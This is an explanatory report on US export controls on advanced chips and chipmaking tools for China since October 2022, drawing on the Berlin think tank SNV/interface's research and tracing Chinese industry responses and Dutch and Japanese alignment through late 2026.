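# Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and interface on semiconductor export controls against China

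## What did the United States restrict, and who analysed it in Berlin?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for selling China the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad are called export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. The US government then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow, because some of the machines come only from there, and European governments had to take positions on a policy they had not designed. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a Berlin think tank that renamed itself interface in 2024, has studied the controls from a European perspective, mostly through the researchers Jan-Peter Kleinhans and Julia Hess.

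### From design to packaging

A chip is a piece of silicon that can carry many billions of transistors, which act as electrical switches. Engineers design it with specialised software. American companies lead at this stage. Nvidia and AMD design the best-known AI chips, and Synopsys and Cadence sell much of the software. Machines in a fabrication plant, or fab, then build the circuit layer by layer on a round silicon wafer. One machine deposits a thin film, a lithography machine prints the circuit pattern with light, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film, and inspection machines check for faults. The cycle repeats dozens of times. Another plant then cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and packages each one with its electrical connections.

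The chip industry labels each generation of manufacturing with a process node, a figure in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean newer generations. AI chips need recent nodes, but many car, industrial and power chips are still made on mature nodes (20 nm and above).

Many chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. According to interface's 2024 strategy paper *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*, TSMC made essentially all cutting-edge AI chips for cloud computing, but Taiwan had very little capacity for advanced memory chips, in which South Korean firms lead. Finished wafers mostly go to Taiwan, China and Malaysia for packaging.

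The fabs depend on their suppliers. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind, and it relies on the German company Zeiss for the optics. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in deposition and etching. Japan has its own toolmakers and leads in several chemicals, including photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography.

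A supplier in this chain can become a point of control because its customers cannot easily replace it. New competitors face steep barriers to entry, and suppliers develop their products in close contact with the fabs that buy them. Switching is hard even between fabs at the same node. Interface points out that a customer with a chip designed for TSMC's 7 nm process cannot simply take it to Samsung's. A government with authority over one such supplier can therefore hold up a production line on another continent. But no country, including the United States, has all the steps at home, so countries depend on one another.

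### The controls of October 2022

US policy had long tolerated Chinese progress as long as the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead, which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale". On 16 September 2022, he said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

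Three weeks later, on 7 October, BIS issued the rules. Their official justification is narrower than Sullivan's speech. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) cites nuclear and missile development, military modernisation and the surveillance of Chinese citizens, and does not set out to maximise a commercial lead. But the rules worked in the direction Sullivan had described, because they set fixed technical limits that leave a buyer further behind each year as the best chips improve.

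BIS required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip widely used for AI, met both conditions. The same rule covered computers containing such chips, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to most applications. It expected about 1,600 applications a year under this part of the package, out of 1,700 in total.

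Under a separate rule, a seller needs a licence even for many less advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

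For chipmaking tools BIS used two methods. It added eleven types of machine to its control list, all of them for deposition, and described them very specifically, down to the metal and the temperature. It also required a licence for any item under US export rules, however ordinary, if the seller knows that it will help make advanced chips at a fab in China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds that make a fab "advanced":

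| Type of chip | What it does | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Calculation | 16 or 14 nm and below, with non-planar transistors (a three-dimensional design) |
| DRAM | Working memory | 18 nm half-pitch or less |
| NAND flash | Storage | 128 layers or more |

Licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs above these thresholds faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would decide case by case for multinationals' fabs in China. BIS also restricted goods that would help China build its own chipmaking tools, which matters for whether Chinese toolmakers can replace the restricted foreign tools.

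The restrictions on "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and companies, took effect on 12 October. US persons need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, and BIS presumes denial here too. Support includes shipping and servicing, even of goods that US export law does not otherwise cover. An American therefore needs a licence to maintain an entirely foreign machine in an advanced Chinese fab, or to arrange its delivery. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research had made it too hard for US persons to know what their work would be used for.

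### The foreign direct product rule

Controls that applied only within the United States would not have worked, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology or software. BIS had already used the rule in 2020 against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

The test for advanced chips has three parts. The chip must meet the performance threshold. It must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major component is itself such a product. And the seller must know that the chip is going to China, or into a computer that is going there. Leading fabs everywhere use some American tools and software, so in practice their chips rarely fail the second part. A foundry in Taiwan making an AI chip for a Chinese designer needs permission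 from the US government even if no American company takes part in the sale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a second version for supercomputers and widened a third for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exports need a licence. The 28 include seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies Megvii and iFlytek. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts depend on American technology but are made in other countries, so ordinary controls would not cover them.

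The United States imposed these controls alone. Under the rule, multilateral controls would replace the American ones if an international regime adopted them, but the obvious candidate, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 member states, including Russia, and decides by consensus. For lithography, where no American firm leads, the US government turned directly to the Dutch and Japanese governments.

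### What changed between 2023 and late 2026

Nvidia had responded to the first rules with the A800, a version of the A100 whose slower connection to other chips put it below the 600-gigabyte condition. In October 2023, BIS dropped that condition and introduced two measures. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by bit length, as the old rules did, and performance density divides the result by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest control applied to chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test stops a buyer from assembling the same computing power out of many small, efficient chips. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim of the package as closing loopholes.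 The package took effect on 17 November 2023.

In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, and on 24 more types of chipmaking tools. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and created a foreign direct product rule for tools, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands from that rule.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives 15 May as the date by which most companies had to comply. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so they never had to.

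The H20 is a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits for China. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In August, the government announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue. Washington had until then presented the controls as a matter of security, which is hard to reconcile with charging a fee.

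In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended for one year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations. The suspension ends on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extends it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The larger break with 2022 came in January 2026 and concerned the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on certain conditions. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the official measure, more than three times the 2022 threshold. The new policy is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping the largest possible lead, and looks closer to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

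Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. If that is right, reluctance at the top of BIS does not seem to explain the low volume. China had by then set up its own import controls. In August, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported limited deliveries under Chinese import permits. The American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

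Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it from data centres abroad, which a BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides companies based in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for US-based companies, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

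The rule took effect on the day that Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two were friendly in public, but Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. On 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. The H200 policy was still in place in early December. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, dated 2 December, describes a reversal of that policy as one possible scenario and a muddle between dealmaking and strict enforcement as the most likely outcome.

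### The think tank in Berlin

SNV says it has worked as an independent think tank on technology policy since 2014. Its first audience was German, and it covered AI, cyber security, government surveillance and platform regulation as well as chips. By 2024 it was working increasingly on European policy, which interface gives as the reason for the name change on its *About us* page. The organisation also said it wanted a name that was easier to pronounce. Its headquarters stayed in Berlin.

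The chip programme is called Global Chip Dynamics. Kleinhans leads it, and Hess is its senior policy researcher. Their interest in the subject predates the American controls by about two years, and the early papers deal mainly with supply chains and European subsidies. In order of publication, the relevant papers are:

- 2020: Kleinhans and Nurzat Baisakova, *The Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, a technology primer for policymakers.
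- 2021: Kleinhans, *The Lack of Semiconductor Manufacturing in Europe*, which calls a 2 nm fab in Europe a bad investment.
- 2021: Kleinhans and Hess, *Understanding the Global Chip Shortages*, on why supply broke down during the pandemic.
- June 2022: Kleinhans, Hess and Denkena (2022), *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #1*, on government monitoring of the supply chain.
- 2022: numbers 2 and 3 of the same series, on mapping the industry and on crisis tools.
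- 2022: a report on China's chip industry.
- 2023: *Running on Ice*, with Rhodium Group, on Chinese chipmakers after the October 2022 controls.
- 2024: *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*, on what European governments want from their chip industries.

The European Union funded the 2022 report on China. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Mercator Foundation, a private German foundation, funded the chip programme, according to the 2024 strategy paper, which adds that its views are not necessarily theirs. The Dutch government has a direct stake in the subject because ASML is a Dutch company and The Hague decides on its export licences. It therefore had reason to welcome the paper's argument that European suppliers are a strategic asset, though that is not evidence against the argument.

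## What did the think tank find about China's chip industry under the controls?

Four months before the American rules, Kleinhans (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission*, told advisers to the US Congress that China's chip industry was gaining ground in design, manufacturing and packaging but still depended on foreign companies for software, machines, chemicals and wafers. In late 2022, with the controls in force, Kleinhans and John Lee, the director of East West Futures, wrote in *China Semiconductor Observatory Baseline Report 2022* (Kleinhans and Lee, 2022) that they expected the controls to freeze parts of the industry while the rest kept growing.

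### Where China was strong in 2022

China's clearest strength was manufacturing on mature nodes. It had more capacity than any other country at 180 nm and above, and only Taiwan had more between 40 and 180 nm. China was also expanding fastest. Kleinhans told the commission that toolmakers had shipped equipment worth $94 billion to China between early 2017 and early 2022, 2.6 times as much as to the United States. None of it was for cutting-edge nodes, because China could not buy EUV machines even before October 2022. The total overstates what Chinese companies gained, since it includes tools for foreign-owned fabs in China. But SMIC, China's largest foundry, was building three fabs, each designed for 100,000 wafers a month at 28 nm or above.

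These chips matter to Europe. Kleinhans and Lee expected about half of the car chip market to still depend on mature nodes in 2030, because many designs do not work at much smaller sizes.

China had 134 packaging plants, more than any other country, and its three largest contractors held 35 percent of the world market for contract packaging. Their technology was behind that of the Taiwanese and American leaders. Some Chinese companies hoped that advanced packaging, which can join several small chips into one unit, would give them better performance without newer nodes, but Kleinhans and Lee left open whether it would.

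Kleinhans and Lee based their case for Chinese chip design on a list of two dozen recent products, from server processors to chips for self-driving cars. The October 2022 controls had so far affected only one of them, Biren's BR100. They argued that commercial demand drove most of this work. Alibaba, for instance, wanted its own processors in 20 percent of its servers by 2024, much as American cloud companies design theirs. In a later chapter, *Challenges of a rising Chinese chip design ecosystem* (2023), they called it highly likely that Chinese designers would gain global market share during the decade despite the controls. However, TSMC makes all nine of the chips for which their list names a manufacturer, which suggests that Chinese designers rely heavily on it.

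### Where it was weak

China could make few advanced chips of its own. SMIC had produced some 7 nm chips, but five years after it introduced its 28 nm process, everything at 28 nm and below brought in less than a tenth of its revenue. Kleinhans and Lee concluded that SMIC was concentrating on mature nodes. They also saw signs that it might be avoiding attention, because it never announced its 7 nm process and stopped publishing revenue by node in 2022. They said SMIC might change course if the Chinese state freed it from commercial pressure. Otherwise, they expected China to depend on foreign fabs for the most advanced chips throughout the decade.

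Chip designers also need electronic design automation (EDA) software, which simulates how a design will behave on a particular fab's process. A design can take more than 40 steps, and only Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, all based in the United States, covered the whole sequence for every type of chip. They held over 80 percent of the world market and about 90 percent or more of China's. About 50 Chinese companies sold EDA software, but most covered only a few of the steps. *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* (Kleinhans 2022) uses the software as a test case for the ideal target of export controls, an indispensable product that very few companies sell and newcomers struggle to copy. At the leading edge, a Chinese supplier would also have to develop its software with TSMC or Samsung, and neither was likely to agree under the controls.

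Chinese toolmakers met only about 15 percent of domestic demand for chipmaking equipment, according to one foreign estimate, although their revenue had tripled between 2018 and 2021. A Chinese market study of ten types of tool found that domestic suppliers met 1 to 10 percent of demand for four types and 20 to 30 percent for another four. They passed 80 percent only for debonding machines, which separate wafers from a temporary support. In lithography, the hardest area, the leading Chinese maker, SMEE, sold machines for 90 nm production, and reports of a 28 nm machine were unconfirmed. Kleinhans and Lee thought China was unlikely to have a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine before 2030.

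In June 2022 Kleinhans had warned that broad controls might help these weak suppliers, because Chinese fabs would come to see American tools as a business risk and buy local ones where they could. American and allied toolmakers spent 10 to 15 percent of their revenue on research, and China accounted for more than 30 percent of equipment sales, so lost sales would also cut into the research that kept them ahead. He asked whether the United States would prefer a Chinese industry that was mostly self-reliant but several generations behind, or one that still relied on Western technology and competed successfully in some markets.

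### *Running on Ice*

*Running on Ice*, which the American research firm Rhodium Group wrote with Kleinhans and Hess in 2023, reports that the controls on AI chips left a large market untouched because they applied only above a performance limit of 4,800. That figure is a chip's speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

- The T820, a phone chip from the Chinese designer UNISOC, performs 8 TOPS at 8 bits. 8 × 8 = 64, or about 1 percent of the limit.
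- The Journey 5, a chip for self-driving cars from Horizon Robotics, performs 128 TOPS at 8 bits. 128 × 8 = 1,024, or about 21 percent.

Both results are also below 1,600, the lower limit that BIS introduced for dense chips in October 2023. Rhodium Group expected such companies to stay competitive abroad for years, but noted that Washington could change the limits at any time.

On chips below the controls' limits, the note mostly covers mature nodes. Over the following three to five years, China was due to add enough capacity at 50–180 nm to start about 0.9 million more wafers a month, and the rest of the world 1.1 million. China would thus account for 45 percent of the new capacity, but its share of all capacity would rise only from about 30 to 35 percent because so many fabs already existed elsewhere. The projection assumes that companies build every fab they have announced.

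Foundry capacity needs to be counted separately because much American capacity at these nodes belongs to companies such as Texas Instruments, which manufacture only their own designs. An American designer without a fab has to use foundries abroad, mainly in Taiwan and China.

| Capacity | 20–45 nm | 50–180 nm |
|---|---|---|
| All fabs, early 2023 | China 27%; China and Taiwan about 60% | China about 30% |
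| All fabs, projected | No figure | China 35% within five years |
| Foundries only, projected | China and Taiwan close to 80% within three to five years | China about 46% within a decade; Taiwan 24% within five years |

The note's summary presents 80 percent and 70 percent as the current foundry shares of China and Taiwan combined. In the body, the 80 percent is a projection, and the 70 percent is probably one too, since it equals the projected 46 percent for China plus 24 percent for Taiwan. Anyone who reads only the summary will therefore think that dependence on the two was higher in 2023 than the data show.

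Capacity does not guarantee sales, so Rhodium Group, Kleinhans and Hess looked at three markets. One was microcontrollers, tiny computers that run everything from washing machines to power grids. Five suppliers had 82 percent of this $20 billion market in 2021, and no Chinese company was in the top ten. Programmers get used to one supplier's software and hesitate to switch. The Chinese company GigaDevice got round this by making chips that could directly replace a popular European product, STMicroelectronics' STM32. When customers had to wait a year or more for the STM32 during the chip shortage, GigaDevice's microcontroller revenue rose from $122 million to $363 million.

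The car chip market is harder to enter. Carmakers tolerate only about ten defective parts in a billion and want guaranteed supply for years. Chinese chips in cars were mostly limited to functions such as seat control and lighting. But an electric car contains more than $1,000 worth of chips, about three times as much as a conventional car, and Chinese brands held over 80 percent of China's electric car market. The note predicted that these brands would buy more from local suppliers, partly because they feared American controls would spread to car chips.

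Phone chips were the most exposed of the three. UNISOC's global market share grew from under 3 percent in 2019 to over 10 percent in 2022, largely because earlier American controls had crippled Huawei's chip business. But phone chips need new nodes, and TSMC made UNISOC's T820 on a 6 nm process with EUV. The performance limit did not protect UNISOC from losing TSMC as its foundry.

The note criticizes the controls on memory most. BIS justified them by saying that advanced memory chips could be used in weapons of mass destruction, but memory is largely a commodity, and Chinese companies had been gaining market share in it. Rhodium Group doubted that Japan and European governments would accept the security argument and asked whether Washington might next extend it to other commercial chips. The criticism is stronger for NAND flash than for DRAM, because the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips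 is made of DRAM. A company that makes good DRAM is therefore closer to making a part that BIS had a clearer reason to restrict.

The note's example was YMTC, China's main NAND maker. By some estimates it had almost 5 percent of world sales before the October 2022 controls, and BIS put it on the Entity List that December. According to the note, the listing pushed YMTC out of the competitive market, and a later $7 billion state rescue did little to replace the American tools and software it could no longer get. But the note made this judgment only months after the listing and gives no later sales figures, so it documents a severe shock but not a lasting exit.

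### The forecasts against the record

Kleinhans and Lee had planned another report on the effects of the controls for late 2023. Their January 2023 chapter is the newest title on China in the chip section of interface's *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications*. Hess's later titles in that section cover European policy and the environmental impact of chipmaking, and interface now lists Kleinhans as a former team member. Evidence on the controls' later effects comes from other sources.

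Mature-node manufacturing has moved in the direction they forecast. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* puts China's share of world production of these chips at around 31 percent at the end of 2023, up from 17 percent in 2015, and cites a projection by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce of 39 percent of capacity by 2027. These figures cover a different range of chips from the earlier note, and the 2027 figure is a forecast, so they support the trend more than the exact numbers. There are also signs of the expected shift in the car industry. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *Securing European Chip R&D as Chinese Competition Intensifies* describes Chinese carmakers announcing models that run entirely on domestic chips, and European suppliers losing ground in China as a result, though the announcements don't show that these models have reached mass production.

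The forecast about phone and car chips held for more than three years, until the BIS rule of November 2026. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer* (经济观察报), explains the rule's effect on foundries. Before the rule, a foundry or an approved packaging company could certify that a Chinese designer's chip had no more than 30 billion transistors and deliver it without a licence. BIS has closed that route for chips at 16 nm and below. Designers can ask BIS to classify a chip in advance, and production can go ahead if BIS finds that the controls do not cover it. Otherwise they wait for a decision on each case or look for a fab in mainland China.

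TSMC made both the T820 and the Journey 5 at 16 nm or below, so their successors could need such a decision even if they perform far below 4,800. According to market reports, TSMC had paused affected orders, but the company had not answered the newspaper's questions. Rhodium Group had correctly warned that Washington could change the rules, though Rhodium expected a change in the performance limits.

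SMIC's progress on advanced nodes is harder to reconcile with the picture from 2022. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. SMIC makes the chip on N+3, its third-generation 7 nm process. The process packs 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*.

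SMIC does this with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before EUV, and prints the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass adds cost and a chance of error. SMIC therefore pays more for a density that TSMC reached years ago. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds N+3 significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Huawei's history is a good measure of the delay. In 2020 it was among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process, but its best phone chip in 2026 is made on a less advanced one. Ahmad and Wagner found that a low-power Apple core did 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Apple's better designs account for part of that gap. The 2020 rule against Huawei and the block on EUV caused the original setback. Both predate the October 2022 controls,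 so the comparison cannot isolate what the later rules added.

Huawei makes up for weaker AI chips by using more of them. MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, reported in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 gave twice the computing power of an Nvidia system with 72 chips, but used four times the electricity. The Huawei system has 384 chips, so each delivers a little over a third of the Nvidia chip's performance, and each calculation takes twice the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, but it also needs fabs to make five times as many chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) identifies fab capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design ability.

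China's memory industry has recovered better than *Running on Ice* seemed to suggest it would, at least in DRAM. CXMT, the country's leading DRAM maker, had revenue of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 613 percent in a year, according to Zhang (2026), *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, in the state newspaper *Global Times*. A worldwide shortage had pushed up prices, so revenue exaggerates the technical progress. The Kirin teardown is better evidence of that progress. Some of Huawei's phones contained CXMT memory from a process roughly one generation behind the Samsung memory in others, and Samsung has made its more advanced memory in volume since 2022. CXMT has since announced mass production of a newer generation. These results don't show whether the forecast for YMTC was right, because YMTC makes a different kind of memory and was on the Entity List.

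The teardown gives only indirect evidence about China's suppliers. Ahmad and Wagner found a single library of basic circuit blocks in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC offers designers one library for density and another for speed. They attribute the difference to SMIC's smaller customer base and to limited Chinese design software, which fits the forecast for EDA. A teardown can reveal how SMIC printed a pattern but not whose machines it used, so SMIC's N+3 process is not evidence that Chinese toolmakers have closed the gap of 2022.

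### Slowed down or spurred on?

People who think the controls have slowed China can cite long waits for chips as well as the Kirin. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst at Maybank who said that SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as the AI company DeepSeek waited over a year for the latest chips. Another analyst estimated that Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Chinese companies got roughly 30 percent of their AI computing power from data centres abroad, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected that rented capacity to nearly triple during 2027. After the November rule, Tencent said that its next generation of AI models could take longer, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data centre plans.

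The opposite view is that the controls have given Chinese suppliers customers they would not otherwise have had. TSMC once made Biren's BR100 chip, but Biren says Chinese companies now do its manufacturing and packaging (Yicai Global, 2026, *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*). SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 percent of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Huawei has brought forward its next Ascend AI chip by three quarters, to early 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

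Investors were less sure that domestic suppliers could fill the gap. Biren's shares fell almost 25 percent on 25 November, and those of several rivals fell sharply after the rule took effect.

The two views are compatible, because a Chinese fab can win more of the domestic market while its chips remain worse and scarcer than foreign ones. That is roughly what has happened in AI and phone chips. It is close to the first of the two outcomes Kleinhans described in June 2022, a more self-reliant industry that is some generations behind.

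It is harder to say how much of the substitution the controls caused. Beijing had set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2025 long before October 2022, and when *Running on Ice* appeared, Chinese companies still made only around 7 percent of the chips the country used. Beijing's own import controls also encourage the use of domestic chips. It withheld approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. Industry observers in *Global Times* called the move to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them. If they are right, looser controls would not win back the lost customers, but the controls also no longer drive the change.

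The evidence that the controls limit advanced production is firmer, because it rests on measurements of actual chips and on a shortage that buyers face now. The November rule is likely to worsen that shortage, because designers who lose access to TSMC for phone and car chips will turn to SMIC, where AI companies are already waiting for capacity.

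## How did the Netherlands and Japan align with Washington, and is the alignment holding?

SMIC's capacity depends partly on machines from two American allies. For years it bought immersion DUV lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. These machines project light through a film of water. Japan's Tokyo Electron sells deposition and etching tools that compete with American ones. In October 2022, BIS stopped American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese fabs but did not restrict most of this foreign equipment.

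In the foreword to *The Post-October 7 World* (Allen, Yeon et al., 2023), a collection of essays from the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen warns that the American policy will most likely backfire if other countries sell China what US companies no longer can. US companies would lose a lot of revenue in China, and the United States would gain only a short-lived security benefit. That risk is clearest in deposition and etching, where a Chinese fab can switch from an American supplier to a Japanese one. In advanced lithography no American company has sales to lose, so the United States depended on the Dutch government for any effective control.

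### Advanced chips from older machines

China had been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019. In July 2022, the research firm TechInsights reported that SMIC had made 7 nm chips without them. Yeon, who wrote the South Korean essay, thinks this report helped persuade Washington to abandon its policy of staying two generations ahead.

SMIC managed it by exposing the same layer more than once. The finest pattern a machine can print in a single exposure follows from a standard formula:

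smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion DUV machine uses light of 193 nm and has an NA of 1.35, so its smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Lines must therefore be at least 72 nm apart. The tightest wiring in TSMC's first 7 nm process repeats every 40 nm, yet TSMC made those chips with immersion DUV.

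A fab can get below the limit by splitting the pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every second line, then coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Each exposure stays within the machine's limit, but the finished lines are half as far apart. Another method deposits a film on the sides of each printed line and uses the film as the new pattern. Both methods need extra etching, and the second also needs extra deposition, so controls on etching and deposition tools also make it harder to do without EUV. An EUV machine uses 13.5 nm light and can print such a pattern in one exposure.

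The second exposure must line up with the first to within a few nanometres, or some lines will end up too close together. This alignment error, called overlay, largely determines whether an immersion machine is good enough for this work, and the Dutch government later used it to decide which machines to control.

### How The Hague moved from EUV to DUV

In late 2018, ASML applied for a licence to ship two EUV machines to China, most likely to SMIC. The United States learned of the application through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Korteweg, who wrote the Dutch essay in the CSIS collection, says that Washington first tried to block the sale under its own rules, but the machines contained too little American content for those rules to apply. Washington then turned to diplomacy, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale in The Hague in June 2019. In July, Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly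 received an intelligence report at the White House on what China could do with EUV. The Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence.

In October 2020, the Dutch Ministry of Defence argued that EUV exports to China would make it considerably more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced weapons that China had developed itself. The ministry also cited the American request as a reason.

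Immersion DUV was harder to restrict because ASML had already sold so much of it. In November 2020, ASML told the US government that the technology had become "trailing edge", and Korteweg had the impression that Dutch policymakers also considered it less sensitive than EUV. After the October 2022 controls, American officials and senators travelled to the Netherlands to argue for a wider restriction. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in December that this would go too far, and complained that American chip companies could still trade with China while ASML had given up its EUV sales there. American toolmakers were making the same complaint about their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

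Rutte visited President Biden on 17 January 2023, four days after the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida. On 27 January, Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts, and the three governments reached an understanding on new controls. The Dutch government gave the first details of its controls on 8 March and announced the full rule on 23 June. The rule took effect on 1 September.

The rule required licences for EUV and for immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. It also covered several deposition tools, which affected another Dutch company, ASM International. Chinese customers had time to stock up. ASML's sales to China rose 64.8 percent in the first half of 2023, to $2.58 billion, and the company said it would keep shipping immersion machines under existing licences until the end of the year.

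The Dutch government has widened the rule twice since then. In September 2024 it added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, older immersion machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nm. BIS had claimed authority over sales of these two models to advanced Chinese fabs in October 2023, so the Dutch change returned the licensing decision to the Dutch government. In April 2025 the government added some measuring and inspection equipment.

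Dutch officials told Korteweg that they would have reached the same policy on their own, given more time. Dutch business circles widely believed that American pressure was decisive. Korteweg doubts that the Netherlands would have adopted the 2023 rule without it, and the order of events supports him. In 2019, 2023 and 2024, the Dutch government acted after the United States had asked for a restriction or imposed one. However, the Dutch government chose the form of its controls, and the 2024 change shows that it wanted to keep control of the decision.

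### Japan's reasoning

The American use of export controls against a particular country surprised the Japanese government more than the likely damage to Japanese companies did. Japan had built its own export controls to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Suzuki, who wrote the collection's Japanese essay, says officials worried that they might now have to use them for strategic purposes as well.

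Japan had a bad precedent from its 2019 dispute with South Korea, when it made it harder to export three products, including hydrogen fluoride, a chemical used in chipmaking. Japan's sales fell, and South Korea built up its own production. Suzuki describes a general view in Japan that such pressure has limited effect and may strengthen foreign competitors.

At first Japan waited to see how the American rules would work. It had no fabs making such advanced chips, and its toolmakers relied mainly on their own technology. Waiting soon became difficult because American companies complained that Japanese and Dutch competitors were profiting from the controls. The Japanese government spent more than six months negotiating with Washington while consulting its own companies. A government can define an advanced chip by the size of its features, but it has to specify chipmaking tools one type at a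 time. Japan settled on 23 additional items in May 2023 and began to control them in July.

The decision caused little public argument. The government could act by ministerial ordinance, parliament did not take it up, and the main business associations did not openly oppose it. Suzuki found that toolmakers were not necessarily satisfied but generally accepted that national security required the controls.

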